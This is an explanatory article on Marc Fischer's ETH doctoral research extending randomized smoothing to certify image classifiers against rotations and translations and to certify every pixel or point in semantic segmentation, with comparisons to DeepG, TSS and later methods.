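# Marc Fischer's doctoral work on certified robustness via randomized smoothing

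## Randomized smoothing and the subject of Fischer's thesis

Marc Fischer wrote his doctoral thesis, *Extending Randomized Smoothing to New Application Domains* (2025), at ETH Zurich. Randomized smoothing is a way to guarantee that a model's answer will not change when someone alters its input slightly. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input, takes the most frequent answer, and uses the vote counts to calculate how large an alteration can be without changing that answer. The guarantee has a stated probability of being wrong, such as one in a thousand. Around 2019, the method was used mainly for small changes to pixel values and for models that give one label per image. Fischer's papers with Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev extended it to other kinds of alterations and to models with other kinds of output.

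The bibliography database CSAuthors lists the thesis in its entry *Marc Fischer*, along with papers from 2018 onwards on smoothing, other verification methods and language models. Fischer did his doctorate at ETH in Vechev's group, the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab). He had written his Master's thesis there too, and SRI Lab's *Thesis topics* lists it among the winners of the ETH Medal for 2019. Maurice Weber's ETH thesis, *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), has a similar subject and is easy to confuse with Fischer's. Vechev was one of its four examiners.

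### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that changes too small for a person to notice could switch a network's prediction on a test image to almost anything. The same altered images also tended to fool networks with a different number of layers or different training data, so an attacker does not always need access to the target model. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the problem to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs, so that thousands of tiny changes, each pushing in the same harmful direction, sum to a large change in the output. Researchers still study adversarial examples, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer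 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, rated it the most successful empirical defence, meaning one that relies on tests against known attacks. A failed attack proves very little, because the attack may have been too weak to find an adversarial example that exists near the image.

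Defences have often appeared robust only because the attacks used to test them failed. Most attacks compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error, then take a step that way and repeat. A defence can disrupt this search without removing any adversarial examples, for instance by adding random noise inside the network so that the gradient is no longer useful. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, found that seven relied on this effect, and presented attacks that got around it. Other researchers began checking new defences for five typical signs of the effect, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that this checklist misses some cases. The warning concerned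 defences that inject noise in particular. Smoothing also injects noise, so it matters that its guarantee does not depend on any attack having failed.

Kumari, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, But Verify*, describe the response as a shift from empirical defences to certified ones. A certificate is a proof, or a claim with a stated error probability, that no change to the input within a given limit alters the model's answer. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within that limit.

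### Deterministic verification before 2020

The direct way to obtain a certificate is deterministic verification, which computes bounds on everything the network could output, without sampling. The simplest version uses intervals. If each pixel value may change by up to 0.01, the verifier represents it as a small range, computes the resulting ranges layer by layer, and checks whether the lowest possible score of the right class still exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. This is fast, but the bounds are loose because interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, it puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0, and such errors accumulate with depth. Linear relaxations are more precise because they bound each neuron between straight lines that still depend on its inputs, but they take more computation. Exact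 solvers avoid these errors by splitting the problem into two cases for each ReLU, the most common type of neuron, which either passes its input on or outputs zero. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of cases.

None of these methods scaled to networks for ImageNet, the standard large test, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had stopped at networks with about 100,000 activations (the values that a network computes between input and output), and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours already has 150,528 input values. *Scalable Automated Reasoning for Programs and Deep Learning* (2020), from Vechev's own group, presented ERAN, a state-of-the-art verifier that combined relaxations with exact solvers.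 It could analyse tens of thousands of neurons within seconds, which was still far too few for ImageNet. Networks could also be trained so that loose bounds sufficed, but the strongest such method that Cohen and colleagues compared with smoothing left many of the network's weights at zero.

### The 2019 theorem

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed model from a base model, which can be any ordinary neural network, without needing to analyze the network's interior. It adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every pixel value of the input. The smoothed model returns the class that the base model is most likely to output for such a noisy copy.

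Two groups had already proved guarantees for this construction. Mathias Lecuyer and co-authors used tools from differential privacy, the theory of limiting what a computation reveals about any one record in its data, and Bai Li and co-authors obtained a stronger result from information theory. Both results understated how robust the smoothed model is. Cohen and colleagues proved that its answer for an input x stays the same for every altered input closer to x than

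R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius, measured in ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between two inputs. p_A is the probability that the base model outputs its most likely class, A, on a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from that distribution falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the z that corresponds to a given probability. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73.

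It is easiest to see why Gaussian noise yields such a formula with two classes, where p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x. An attacker who alters x shifts the whole cloud, but after a small shift the old and new clouds still largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. To bound the change, we consider every base model that answers A on a share p_A of the original cloud and find the one that loses the most votes for A after the shift. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that this model has a flat boundary between the classes, perpendicular to the shift. Only the position along the direction of the shift then matters, so the problem reduces to a single bell curve. The boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, because a share p_A of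 the curve must fall on the near side. Class A keeps its majority until the centre of the shifted cloud crosses this boundary. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the limit is the same in every direction and the safe region is a ball.

R is also the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. For any alteration longer than R, there is a base model with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed answer changes. The theorem itself sets no conditions on the base model's architecture or training. Its guarantee covers only the smoothed model, not the base model.

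Guaranteeing that a prediction stays the same is of little use if the prediction is wrong, so the base model has to classify noisy images correctly. A network trained only on clean photographs usually does this badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with noise of the same σ. A higher σ allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image.

### From votes to a certificate

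Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, which works because the formula remains valid with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B.

Their procedure first runs the base model on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and takes the most frequent class as its guess for A. It then draws a fresh batch, normally of 100,000 copies, and counts the votes for that class. The second batch is needed because the class may have come top partly by luck, and reusing the same votes would then overstate its share. From the count, the procedure computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the smallest value of p_A that remains plausible given the votes, at an allowed error probability α. For p_B it uses one minus this bound, as if every remaining vote could have gone to a single other class. If the lower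 bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound for p_A. Otherwise it abstains.

Suppose a second batch has only 100 copies, all of which vote for the same class, and α is 0.001. If the true probability were p, a unanimous vote would occur with probability p^100. The lower bound is the p at which this equals 0.001, so it is 0.001^(1/100), or about 0.933. Since Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5, the certified radius is about 1.5σ. At σ = 0.25, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the radius is about 0.375. A change of that size could shift one pixel value by about 96 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or a hundred pixel values by nearly 10 steps each. If the vote is split, the radius is smaller, and at least 66 of the 100 copies have to agree before the procedure certifies anything.

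The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. A thousand unanimous votes give a radius of about 2.5σ, ten thousand give 3.2σ and a hundred thousand give 3.8σ. The number of samples therefore limits the radius even if the base model always predicts the same class. Disagreement reduces the radius more than a small batch does. If 1% of the 100,000 votes are for other classes, the radius drops from 3.8σ to about 2.3σ, which is less than a thousand unanimous votes give.

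The error probability applies to each certificate separately, so certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 can produce up to ten false certificates on average. The certificate also describes an ideal smoothed model with exact probabilities, whereas a deployed system has to estimate the most likely class by a vote over a finite number of samples. The system will rarely return the wrong class, but an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote close to even and force it to abstain. Abstention was less of a problem on ordinary ImageNet images, occurring in 12% of cases with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000.

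Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, using a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as the base model, and ran certification on 500 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly and certifies at the given radius. For each radius, they reported the noise level with the highest certified accuracy.

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
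|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, and no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images. But each certificate took 110 seconds to compute. On smaller images, where deterministic methods could compete, smoothing did better than the strongest of them at all but the smallest radii, even when it used the same small network as its base model.

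### Pixel noise and single labels

The radii in the table are small in visual terms. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change a thousand of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly all of them. If a rotation altered every value by just 10 steps, the ℓ2 distance would be about 15, five times the largest radius in the table, although a person would see only a slight tilt. Even so, most research on provable robustness had dealt with changes whose size was bounded in this sense, as Li, Weber and colleagues (2020) noted in *Provable Robust Learning Based on Transformation-Specific Smoothing*. The theory does not require this restriction, because smoothing works for arbitrary functions and pixel noise is only one application, as AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020)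 explains. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) extended smoothing to rotations and translations in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*.

The other restriction was on the output, since the sampling procedure counts votes for one class. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) observed in *Center Smoothing* that work on provable robustness had mostly been limited to classifiers and models that output a single number. Many vision systems output far more. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a 3D scan, so one input needs thousands of certificates, each with its own chance of being wrong. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) adapted the method to this task in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*.

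## Certifying rotations and translations, 2020

A rotation has one parameter, its angle, and a translation, which shifts the whole image, has two. Fischer, Baader and Vechev add random noise to these parameters instead of to the pixels. For rotations, their smoothed model rotates the input by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and takes the vote as before. Both σ and the certified radius are then in degrees.

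### Noise on the angle

Let ψ_β(x) be the image x after a transformation with parameter β, for instance a rotation by β degrees. The theorem requires transformations that add up, so that ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{β+γ}(x). Turning the image by γ and then by β must give exactly the same result as turning it once by β + γ. If so, the smoothed model gives the same answer for x and for ψ_γ(x) whenever

‖γ‖ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

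The right-hand side is the 2019 formula, except that p_A and p_B are now probabilities over random angles. The same proof works because an attacker who turns the image by 10° adds 10° to every random angle, which shifts the bell curve of angles without changing its shape. With σ = 30°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 38°. The formula does not include the number of pixels. For translations, γ is a pair of numbers and ‖γ‖ is the length of the shift, so the certificate covers a disc of possible shifts.

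One NeurIPS reviewer called the theory in Fischer and colleagues' paper novel but a fairly incremental step beyond the 2019 result. That is a fair description of the theorem, but most of the difficulty lies in its condition that applying two transformations in a row is the same as applying one with their parameters added, because rotations of real images don't meet it.

### Interpolation error

Shifting a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, because each new value is the average of two old ones. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single shift of the original row by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two results are about 0.61 apart in ℓ2 distance.

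Rotation has the same problem in two dimensions. The rotated pixels no longer line up with the grid, so the software computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones, which is called bilinear interpolation. Rounding colour values to whole steps and losing whatever leaves the frame add further error. The interpolation error is the difference between an image transformed twice and the same image transformed once by the combined amount. It matters because the attacker transforms the image and the smoothed model then transforms it again, while the theorem assumes a single transformation.

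Fischer and colleagues handled interpolation error by adding a second layer of smoothing inside the first. For each random angle, the procedure adds pixel noise to the rotated image thousands of times and computes an ordinary 2019 certificate from the classifier's votes. If that certificate has a radius of at least E, an interpolation error of up to E cannot change the class for that angle.

For some angles the error may still exceed E. If this happens with probability ρ, then in the worst case all those votes went to the wrong class, so the formula replaces p_A with p_A − ρ and p_B with p_B + ρ. In the example above, ρ = 0.05 would cut the radius from 38° to 31°. Fischer and colleagues mostly used ρ = 0.001, which reduces the radius very little.

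Because the two layers of sampling multiply, an ImageNet certificate with 50 random angles and 2,500 noisy copies per angle takes 125,000 runs of the base model. A certificate for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, takes two million runs with 200 angles and 10,000 copies per angle. Another reviewer of the paper listed the number of samples as a weakness that the method inherited from smoothing in general.

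What remains is to find E. Fischer and colleagues proposed three defences, which differ in how they deal with it.

### BaseSPT: ignoring the error

BaseSPT skips the inner smoothing and treats two successive rotations as if they were one rotation by the combined angle. It gives no guarantee, but it is fast and works with an ordinary network without special training. Fischer and colleagues tested it by trying 100 random angles within ±30° for each image and keeping the one that most increased the model's error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this attack reduced the base model's accuracy from 91% to 26%, while the smoothed model scored 85% on the same attacked images. On ImageNet, the base model scored 56% under attack and the smoothed model 76%. Translations of MNIST digits by up to four pixels were harder to defend against, and smoothing raised accuracy from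 3% to only 53%.

A random search is a weak attack, so these scores are little evidence of robustness against a determined attacker. Fischer and colleagues also checked whether the radius from the theorem held anyway. For 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images, they found a rotation within the supposed radius that changed the answer. Retraining the networks with the corners of the images masked reduced this to 10. When they replaced the two successive rotations with a single rotation by the combined angle, the violations disappeared, which showed that interpolation was the cause.

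### DistSPT: bounding the error on training data

DistSPT measures the interpolation error on a sample of training images, sets E slightly above the largest value, and then checks how often this bound holds on further samples. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound held for at least 99% of images. The resulting robustness guarantee is distributional, meaning it applies to images drawn from a data distribution rather than to a specific image.

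The version published at NeurIPS reported scores of 97% on MNIST, 73% on Restricted ImageNet (a subset with ten classes) and 23% on full ImageNet, all for attacks of up to ±30°. The 73% is the share of images that the smoothed model classified correctly, regardless of their certified radii, which the paper listed separately. For a quarter of those images the radius was 12.15° or less, so only about 55% of the test images had a certified radius above 12.15°.

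These numbers were also affected by a programming error. Maurice Weber and Linyi Li, who were developing a competing method, discussed the work with Fischer and colleagues and pointed out the bug. The revised paper of August 2021 corrects the results and gives certified accuracy at each angle:

| Test set | Base model, unaltered images | Certified at 0° | At 10° | At 30° | Images for which the error bound holds |
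|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 89% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 32% | 30% | 25% | 99% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 78% | 74% | 72% | 61% | 97% |
| ImageNet | 38% | 23% | 19% | 9% | 97% |

The correction lowered the MNIST score but improved the radii on Restricted ImageNet, where 61% of images are now certified over the full ±30°. A more serious problem is that both ImageNet rows lack a sound bound on the interpolation error, which would have to cover every angle the attacker might choose. Searching all those angles was too slow for large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error over 10 random angles. They state that this formally restricts the certificate to random attacks, although they found similar values with the full search. The 61% is therefore not a guarantee against an attacker who looks for the worst angle. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows don't have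 this restriction.

A larger E covers more images but lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet, a bound of 0.95 held for 75% of images and gave 12% certified accuracy at 30°. Raising it to 1.35 covered 99% of images but reduced certified accuracy to 6%. With σ = 30° and 50 random angles, at least 49 votes have to agree before the procedure can certify 30°. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of angles from 50 to 200 raised certified accuracy at 30° from 19% to 25%, but also raised the time per image from 90 seconds to 351.

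Keeping E this low required two preprocessing steps. A circular mask blacks out the corners, where rotation moves content out of the frame, and a Gaussian blur removes fine detail, where most of the interpolation error occurs. A reviewer of Fischer and colleagues' paper suspected that the method relied on such tricks, and the paper's measurements support this. The largest error observed on ImageNet was 0.91 with both steps and 75.69 with neither. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.51 with both and 18.17 with neither. The guarantee also depends on the interpolation method. With bicubic interpolation, which uses more neighbouring pixels, the CIFAR-10 bound of 0.55 held for only 27% of images.

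Another reviewer of Fischer and colleagues' paper pointed out that a distributional guarantee has to hold over the entire unknown distribution, which seemed laborious to establish. Sampling makes this feasible, but the guarantee then covers only new images from the same source as the sample. A security camera that records mostly night scenes, for example, would need its own value of E.

### IndivSPT: working back to the original

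An individual guarantee certifies robustness for the particular input received. This is difficult because the input may already have been rotated, and the interpolation error depends on the original image, which the defender has never seen. IndivSPT computes limits on every original that could have produced the received image, then bounds the error over all of them.

The paper works through an example for pixel (5, 1) of a received image, which the attacker rotated by an angle between 23° and 26°. It numbers pixels in steps of two, so the pixel next to (3, 3) is (5, 3). Rotating the pixel's position back by every angle in that range gives positions within a small box in the original image, from 4.06 to 4.21 in the first coordinate and from 2.85 to 3.11 in the second. The pixel's value is a weighted average of the four original pixels around that place, including (3, 3), which has a little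 over a third of the weight.

The other three pixels are unknown, so the calculation allows each of them any value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The received pixel is so bright that (3, 3) would have to be at least 0.73 even if the three unknown pixels were pure white. If they were black, (3, 3) would have to be 2.48, which adds no restriction because pixel values cannot exceed 1. Part of the box lies in a neighbouring group of four pixels, where the same reasoning gives a range from 0.72 to 2.48, and the calculation keeps the wider of the two ranges. Other received pixels restrict (3, 3) in the same way. Together, these restrictions leave the interval [0.73, 1].

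After doing this for every pixel, the procedure repeats with the new intervals in place of the unknown values, ten times in all. It also splits the range of possible angles into pieces. It can discard a piece if some pixel has no possible value, because no original image could have produced the received image at those angles.

On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, the published version reports that the smoothed model classified 98% correctly and certified 76% of those, taking about 46 seconds per image. The revision reports 82% correct and 81% certified, at about 25 seconds per image. Sampling takes nearly all of that time, and the analysis of possible originals takes a quarter of a second. For shifts of up to one pixel, the revision reports 75% correct and 59% certified.

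The method fails on photographs. For ImageNet, the intervals are so wide that the bound on the interpolation error is around 40, while the inner smoothing can handle at most about 2, even though a person can easily recognize the reconstructed images. A reviewer had asked to see such reconstructions for colour photographs, and the paper's appendix shows them. For images, then, the strongest of the three guarantees has been demonstrated only on handwritten digits. The meta-review nevertheless described both the idea and the results as interesting and significant.

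The approach can be easier to apply to data other than images. Changing the volume of a recording multiplies the signal by a constant, so successive changes add up in decibels, apart from rounding. In a test, DistSPT certified 83% of 100 one-second voice commands for volume changes of up to 3 decibels, with an error bound that held for about three quarters of recordings.

### Deterministic bounds and TSS

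Two reviewers of the paper by Fischer and colleagues wanted a closer comparison with earlier methods. The obvious one was DeepG, presented in 2019 by Mislav Balunović and others, including Baader and Vechev. DeepG verifies rotations deterministically, using linear relaxations to bound the values each pixel can take over a range of angles. On MNIST at ±30°, it certified 87% of images in 35 seconds each, and 97% with more computation, while DistSPT certified 85%. On CIFAR-10 at ±10°, DeepG certified 62.5%, about twice as many as DistSPT. Unlike smoothing, however, DeepG could not handle networks and images of ImageNet size.

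*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), by Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), improved on both. Its first version was posted in February 2020, the same month as the paper by Fischer and colleagues. Shifts by whole pixels combine exactly when the image is mirrored at its borders, so TSS adds the noise to the shift. For rotations, it returns to adding noise to the pixels. It rotates the original image to a series of closely spaced angles, 556 of them for CIFAR-10, and computes an ordinary certificate at each. Any angle in between gives an image very close to one of these, and TSS bounds the distance between the two images using a limit on how fast pixel values can change as the angle changes. If every certified radius exceeds that bound, the whole range of angles is certified.

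This avoids double rotation altogether, because TSS only ever turns the original once. It also needs less noise. Neighbouring angles on CIFAR-10 are so close that TSS used pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, while DistSPT needed about 0.2 to absorb its interpolation error. Less noise leaves the base model more accurate, which probably explains much of the difference in the scores that Li and colleagues reported for rotation:

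| Test set and range | DeepG | DistSPT | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | at most 85.8% (±30° only) | 82% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 62.5% | 37% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 10.6% | 22% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | – | 16% (random attacks only) | 30.4% |

The DistSPT column comes from a variant in the revised paper that bounds the error for each test image separately, which allows a smaller E. Each method used its own trained networks, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. TSS was also slow on large images, taking about 2,360 seconds per ImageNet rotation certificate. But its 30.4% holds for every angle in the range, unlike the 16%.

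In the June 2020 version of their paper, Li and colleagues wrote that Fischer's method could defend only against randomized attacks. For the revised results, this is true on ImageNet but too broad elsewhere, and Li and colleagues limited the criticism to ImageNet in the 2021 version.

Fischer and colleagues objected in turn that TSS needs the unaltered image. It can establish that 30.4% of a test set is safe from rotation, so one can expect similar accuracy on new images, but it cannot take an image that somebody may already have rotated and certify that the answer matches the one for the original. DeepG and the per-image variant of DistSPT have the same limitation. Li and colleagues agree that IndivSPT pursues a different goal, and they leave it out of their comparison for that reason. TSS is better suited to a developer who wants to know how robust a model is before releasing it, while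 a system that must certify its answer for each incoming image needs something like IndivSPT, which had so far worked only on very simple images.

TSS also covered combinations of transformations that Fischer's theorem does not. Two rotations add up to a single rotation, and two shifts to a single shift, but a rotation and a shift generally don't add up this way, so the 2020 method certifies one kind of transformation at a time. Its certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rotates an image and also brightens it slightly. TSS certified 26.8% of ImageNet images against rotations of up to 30° combined with brightness changes of up to 20%, and 26.6% when the attacker could also make a very small change to the pixels.

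### GSmooth and General Lipschitz

Later work distinguished transformations that combine neatly from those that don't. *GSmooth* (2022) classed the rotations and translations in both earlier papers as simple cases with convenient mathematical properties, and aimed to certify more complex transformations without those properties.

In *General Lipschitz* (2024), Korzh, Pautov and colleagues considered only transformations where applying two in a row is always equivalent to applying one with some other parameter. This includes shifts, blur, contrast and brightness but excludes rotation with interpolation. Their method calculates how quickly the smoothed model's confidence can fall as the parameter changes, and certifies every value up to the point where the confidence could reach one half. They estimate this rate numerically, which avoids deriving a new formula for each combination of transformations.

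On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 49% of images against shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, compared with 45% for GSmooth and 28% for TSS. When brightness changes of up to 20% were added, their score fell to 46%, while TSS fell to 2%. Contrast changes were much harder to combine with shifts, and they certified only 9% of images for shifts of up to 25 pixels with contrast changes of up to 20%. So much randomness often pushed the smoothed model's confidence in the right class below one half.

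## Certifying every pixel of a segmentation, 2021

An image from Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes, has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so certifying its segmentation means certifying 2,097,152 labels at once. Fischer and colleagues considered two direct ways to apply the 2019 sampling procedure to this task, but neither works in practice.

### Why the direct approaches fail

One approach treats the whole label map as a single class, so two maps count as different votes if they disagree on even one pixel. This is mathematically sound, but hardly any map wins a majority. Even if each pixel independently got its usual label on all but one in a million noisy copies, the usual map would appear in only about 12% of copies.

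The other approach runs the procedure for each pixel separately, on the same noisy copies, and reports the smallest radius. One unstable pixel, such as one on the edge between a car and the road, then sets the radius for the entire image. If the procedure abstains on that pixel, it abstains on the whole image. Errors also accumulate across pixels, so with an error probability of 0.001 per pixel, up to 2,100 certificates could be false on average. Dividing the error probability by the number of pixels solves this, but each pixel then needs stronger evidence and so more samples.

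### How SegCertify works

SegCertify, the method that Fischer and colleagues proposed instead, abstains on individual pixels. It fixes a threshold τ of at least 0.5 in advance, and labels a pixel only if the base model's most likely class there has a probability above τ over the random noise. Putting τ in place of p_A in the 2019 formula gives all labelled pixels the same certified radius:

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

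With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius R is 0.17. Unstable pixels get no label, so they no longer reduce the radius for the other pixels.

SegCertify estimates the probabilities by sampling, in four steps:

1. It runs the base model on a few noisy copies, 10 in the image experiments, and takes each pixel's most frequent class as its guess.
2. It draws a fresh batch of n copies and counts each pixel's votes for the guessed class.
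3. It performs a binomial test for each pixel. The resulting p-value is the probability of getting at least that many votes if the class's true probability were exactly τ.
4. It corrects for the number of tests, labels the pixels that pass and abstains on the others.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, passes a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of pixels and α is the error probability allowed for the whole image. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with α/N, α/(N − 1), α/(N − 2) and so on, stopping at the first failure. The later limits are looser, but the overall error probability is still at most α. If M pixels ought to fail, the first of them to pass wrongly does so while at least M pixels remain, so its limit is at most α/M. Summed over the M pixels, the risk is at most α. Neither correction assumes that errors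 at different pixels are independent, which matters because all pixels share the same noisy copies and neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together.

The 2019 result ensures, with probability at least 1 − α, that for every pixel that received a label, the assigned class keeps a probability above one half under any alteration smaller than R. Fischer and colleagues state their theorem slightly too strongly, claiming that the model with the threshold returns the same label for the altered image. If the class had a probability of 0.76 before the alteration, it could fall to about 0.51, which is below τ, and the model would then abstain. It would not switch to another class, since no other class could exceed τ either. An attacker who stays within the radius may therefore be able to erase labels, but not to replace them with wrong ones.

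### How many votes a pixel needs

For a Cityscapes image and α = 0.001, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.001/2,097,152, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With τ = 0.75 and n = 100, a pixel with 98 agreeing votes has a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and passes, while one with 97 has a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ and fails. A single-pixel image would need only 89 votes, so correcting for about two million tests raises the requirement by nine. Holm's correction lowers the requirement to 97 once about four fifths of the pixels have passed with 98 or more.

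A higher threshold gives a larger radius but needs more samples. At τ = 0.95, even a unanimous vote of 100 has a p-value of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which is too high for a single pixel, let alone two million. Fischer and colleagues used 500 samples at this threshold, and at least 499 of them must agree after the Bonferroni correction.

They also compared the procedures on artificial data with 100 pixels and two classes. The simulated base model mislabelled 99 of the pixels with probability γ and the last with probability 5γ. Treating the map as a single class failed almost as soon as γ rose above zero. Certifying pixels separately worked until the less reliable pixel failed, and then certified nothing. SegCertify also certified fewer pixels as γ approached 0.1, probably because the second batch was too small. A pixel needed about 93 of 100 votes to pass, and one that is right 90% of the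 time usually gets fewer. Fischer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to wrong guesses from the first batch, but that batch had 100 samples, and with two classes and a 10% error rate the majority is almost never wrong. With 1,000 samples in each batch, SegCertify certified nearly all the pixels it should have.

Users who can tolerate a few false certificates per image can relax the correction. In a simulation with a million pixels, allowing a single error greatly increased the number SegCertify could certify.

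### Results on photographs

For the Cityscapes experiments, Fischer and colleagues trained HRNetV2, a large segmentation network, on images with noise of σ = 0.25 and tested it on 100 images. They reported accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, and mean intersection over union (mIoU). Intersection over union is the number of pixels labelled as a given class in both the prediction and the correct map, divided by the number labelled as that class in at least one of them. The mIoU averages this over classes and images, so a model that labels road and sky well but misses pedestrians can have high accuracy and a low mIoU.

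At full resolution with τ = 0.75, SegCertify reached an accuracy of 0.88 and an mIoU of 0.59, and abstained on 11% of pixels. An undefended network, trained without noise, scored 0.97 and 0.81. Most of this loss comes from training on noisy images, since the noise-trained network scored only 0.91 and 0.57 without smoothing. Smoothing raised the mIoU slightly because SegCertify abstained mostly on pixels the network would have got wrong. But it increased the time per image from 0.5 to 93 seconds. Computing p-values took about 30 of those seconds, and Holm's correction took 0.1. Holm's correction improved accuracy over Bonferroni's by only about 0.1 percentage points in this setting.

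At σ = 0.5, accuracy at full resolution collapsed to 0.34. Shrinking the noisy image to half its width and height before segmenting it, then enlarging the result, largely prevented this:

| Resolution | σ | τ | Samples | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 11% |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 40% |
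| Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 10% |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 16% |

Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the noise. The certificate still applies to the full-size image, because the base model can process its noisy input in any way.

Even so, the radii are tiny for images of this size. A Cityscapes image has 6.3 million colour values. An ℓ2 distance of 0.17 spread evenly over them changes each by less than a fiftieth of one step on the 0–255 scale, too little for an ordinary image file to record. An attacker who instead changes values by one full step each can change about 1,850 of them, or 0.03%. Yet in an example that Fischer and colleagues picked by hand, an attack of size 0.16 badly distorted the undefended network's segmentation of a street scene.

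Results were weaker on Pascal Context, a collection of varied photographs with 59 classes. At full resolution and a radius of 0.17, SegCertify had an accuracy of 0.55 and an mIoU of 0.22, and abstained on 22% of pixels. The undefended network had an accuracy of 0.77 and an mIoU of 0.42.

### Results on 3D objects

The ShapeNet experiments used computer models of objects such as chairs and aeroplanes, each represented by 2,048 points on its surface. The network labels each point with the part of the object it belongs to. With 1,000 samples and a radius of 0.17, SegCertify labelled 62% of points correctly and abstained on 32%, while an undefended network labelled 90% correctly. Points are harder to handle than pixels in one respect, because noise can move a point from one part of the object to another and so change its correct label.

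When the network also received the direction the surface faces at each point, accuracy rose to 78% and abstentions fell to 16%. But Fischer and colleagues added noise only to the positions, so this certificate doesn't cover an attacker who alters the directions too. Each object was scaled so that its farthest point lay at distance 1 from the centre, and on that scale the radius allows one point to move by 0.17, or all 2,048 points to move by about 0.004 each.

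### The certificate for 3D rotations

SegCertify can use other kinds of noise if a suitable theorem supplies the radius. In an appendix, Fischer and colleagues combined it with their 2020 method to certify ShapeNet objects against rotation. They described each 3D rotation by three angles, added random noise to all three, and computed the radius with the usual formula. With noise of 0.125 radians (about 7°), they reported 69% accuracy and a radius of 0.085 radians, or 4.8°. Doubling the noise doubled the radius but lowered accuracy to 61%. Rotating a set of points causes no interpolation error because it only changes their coordinates.

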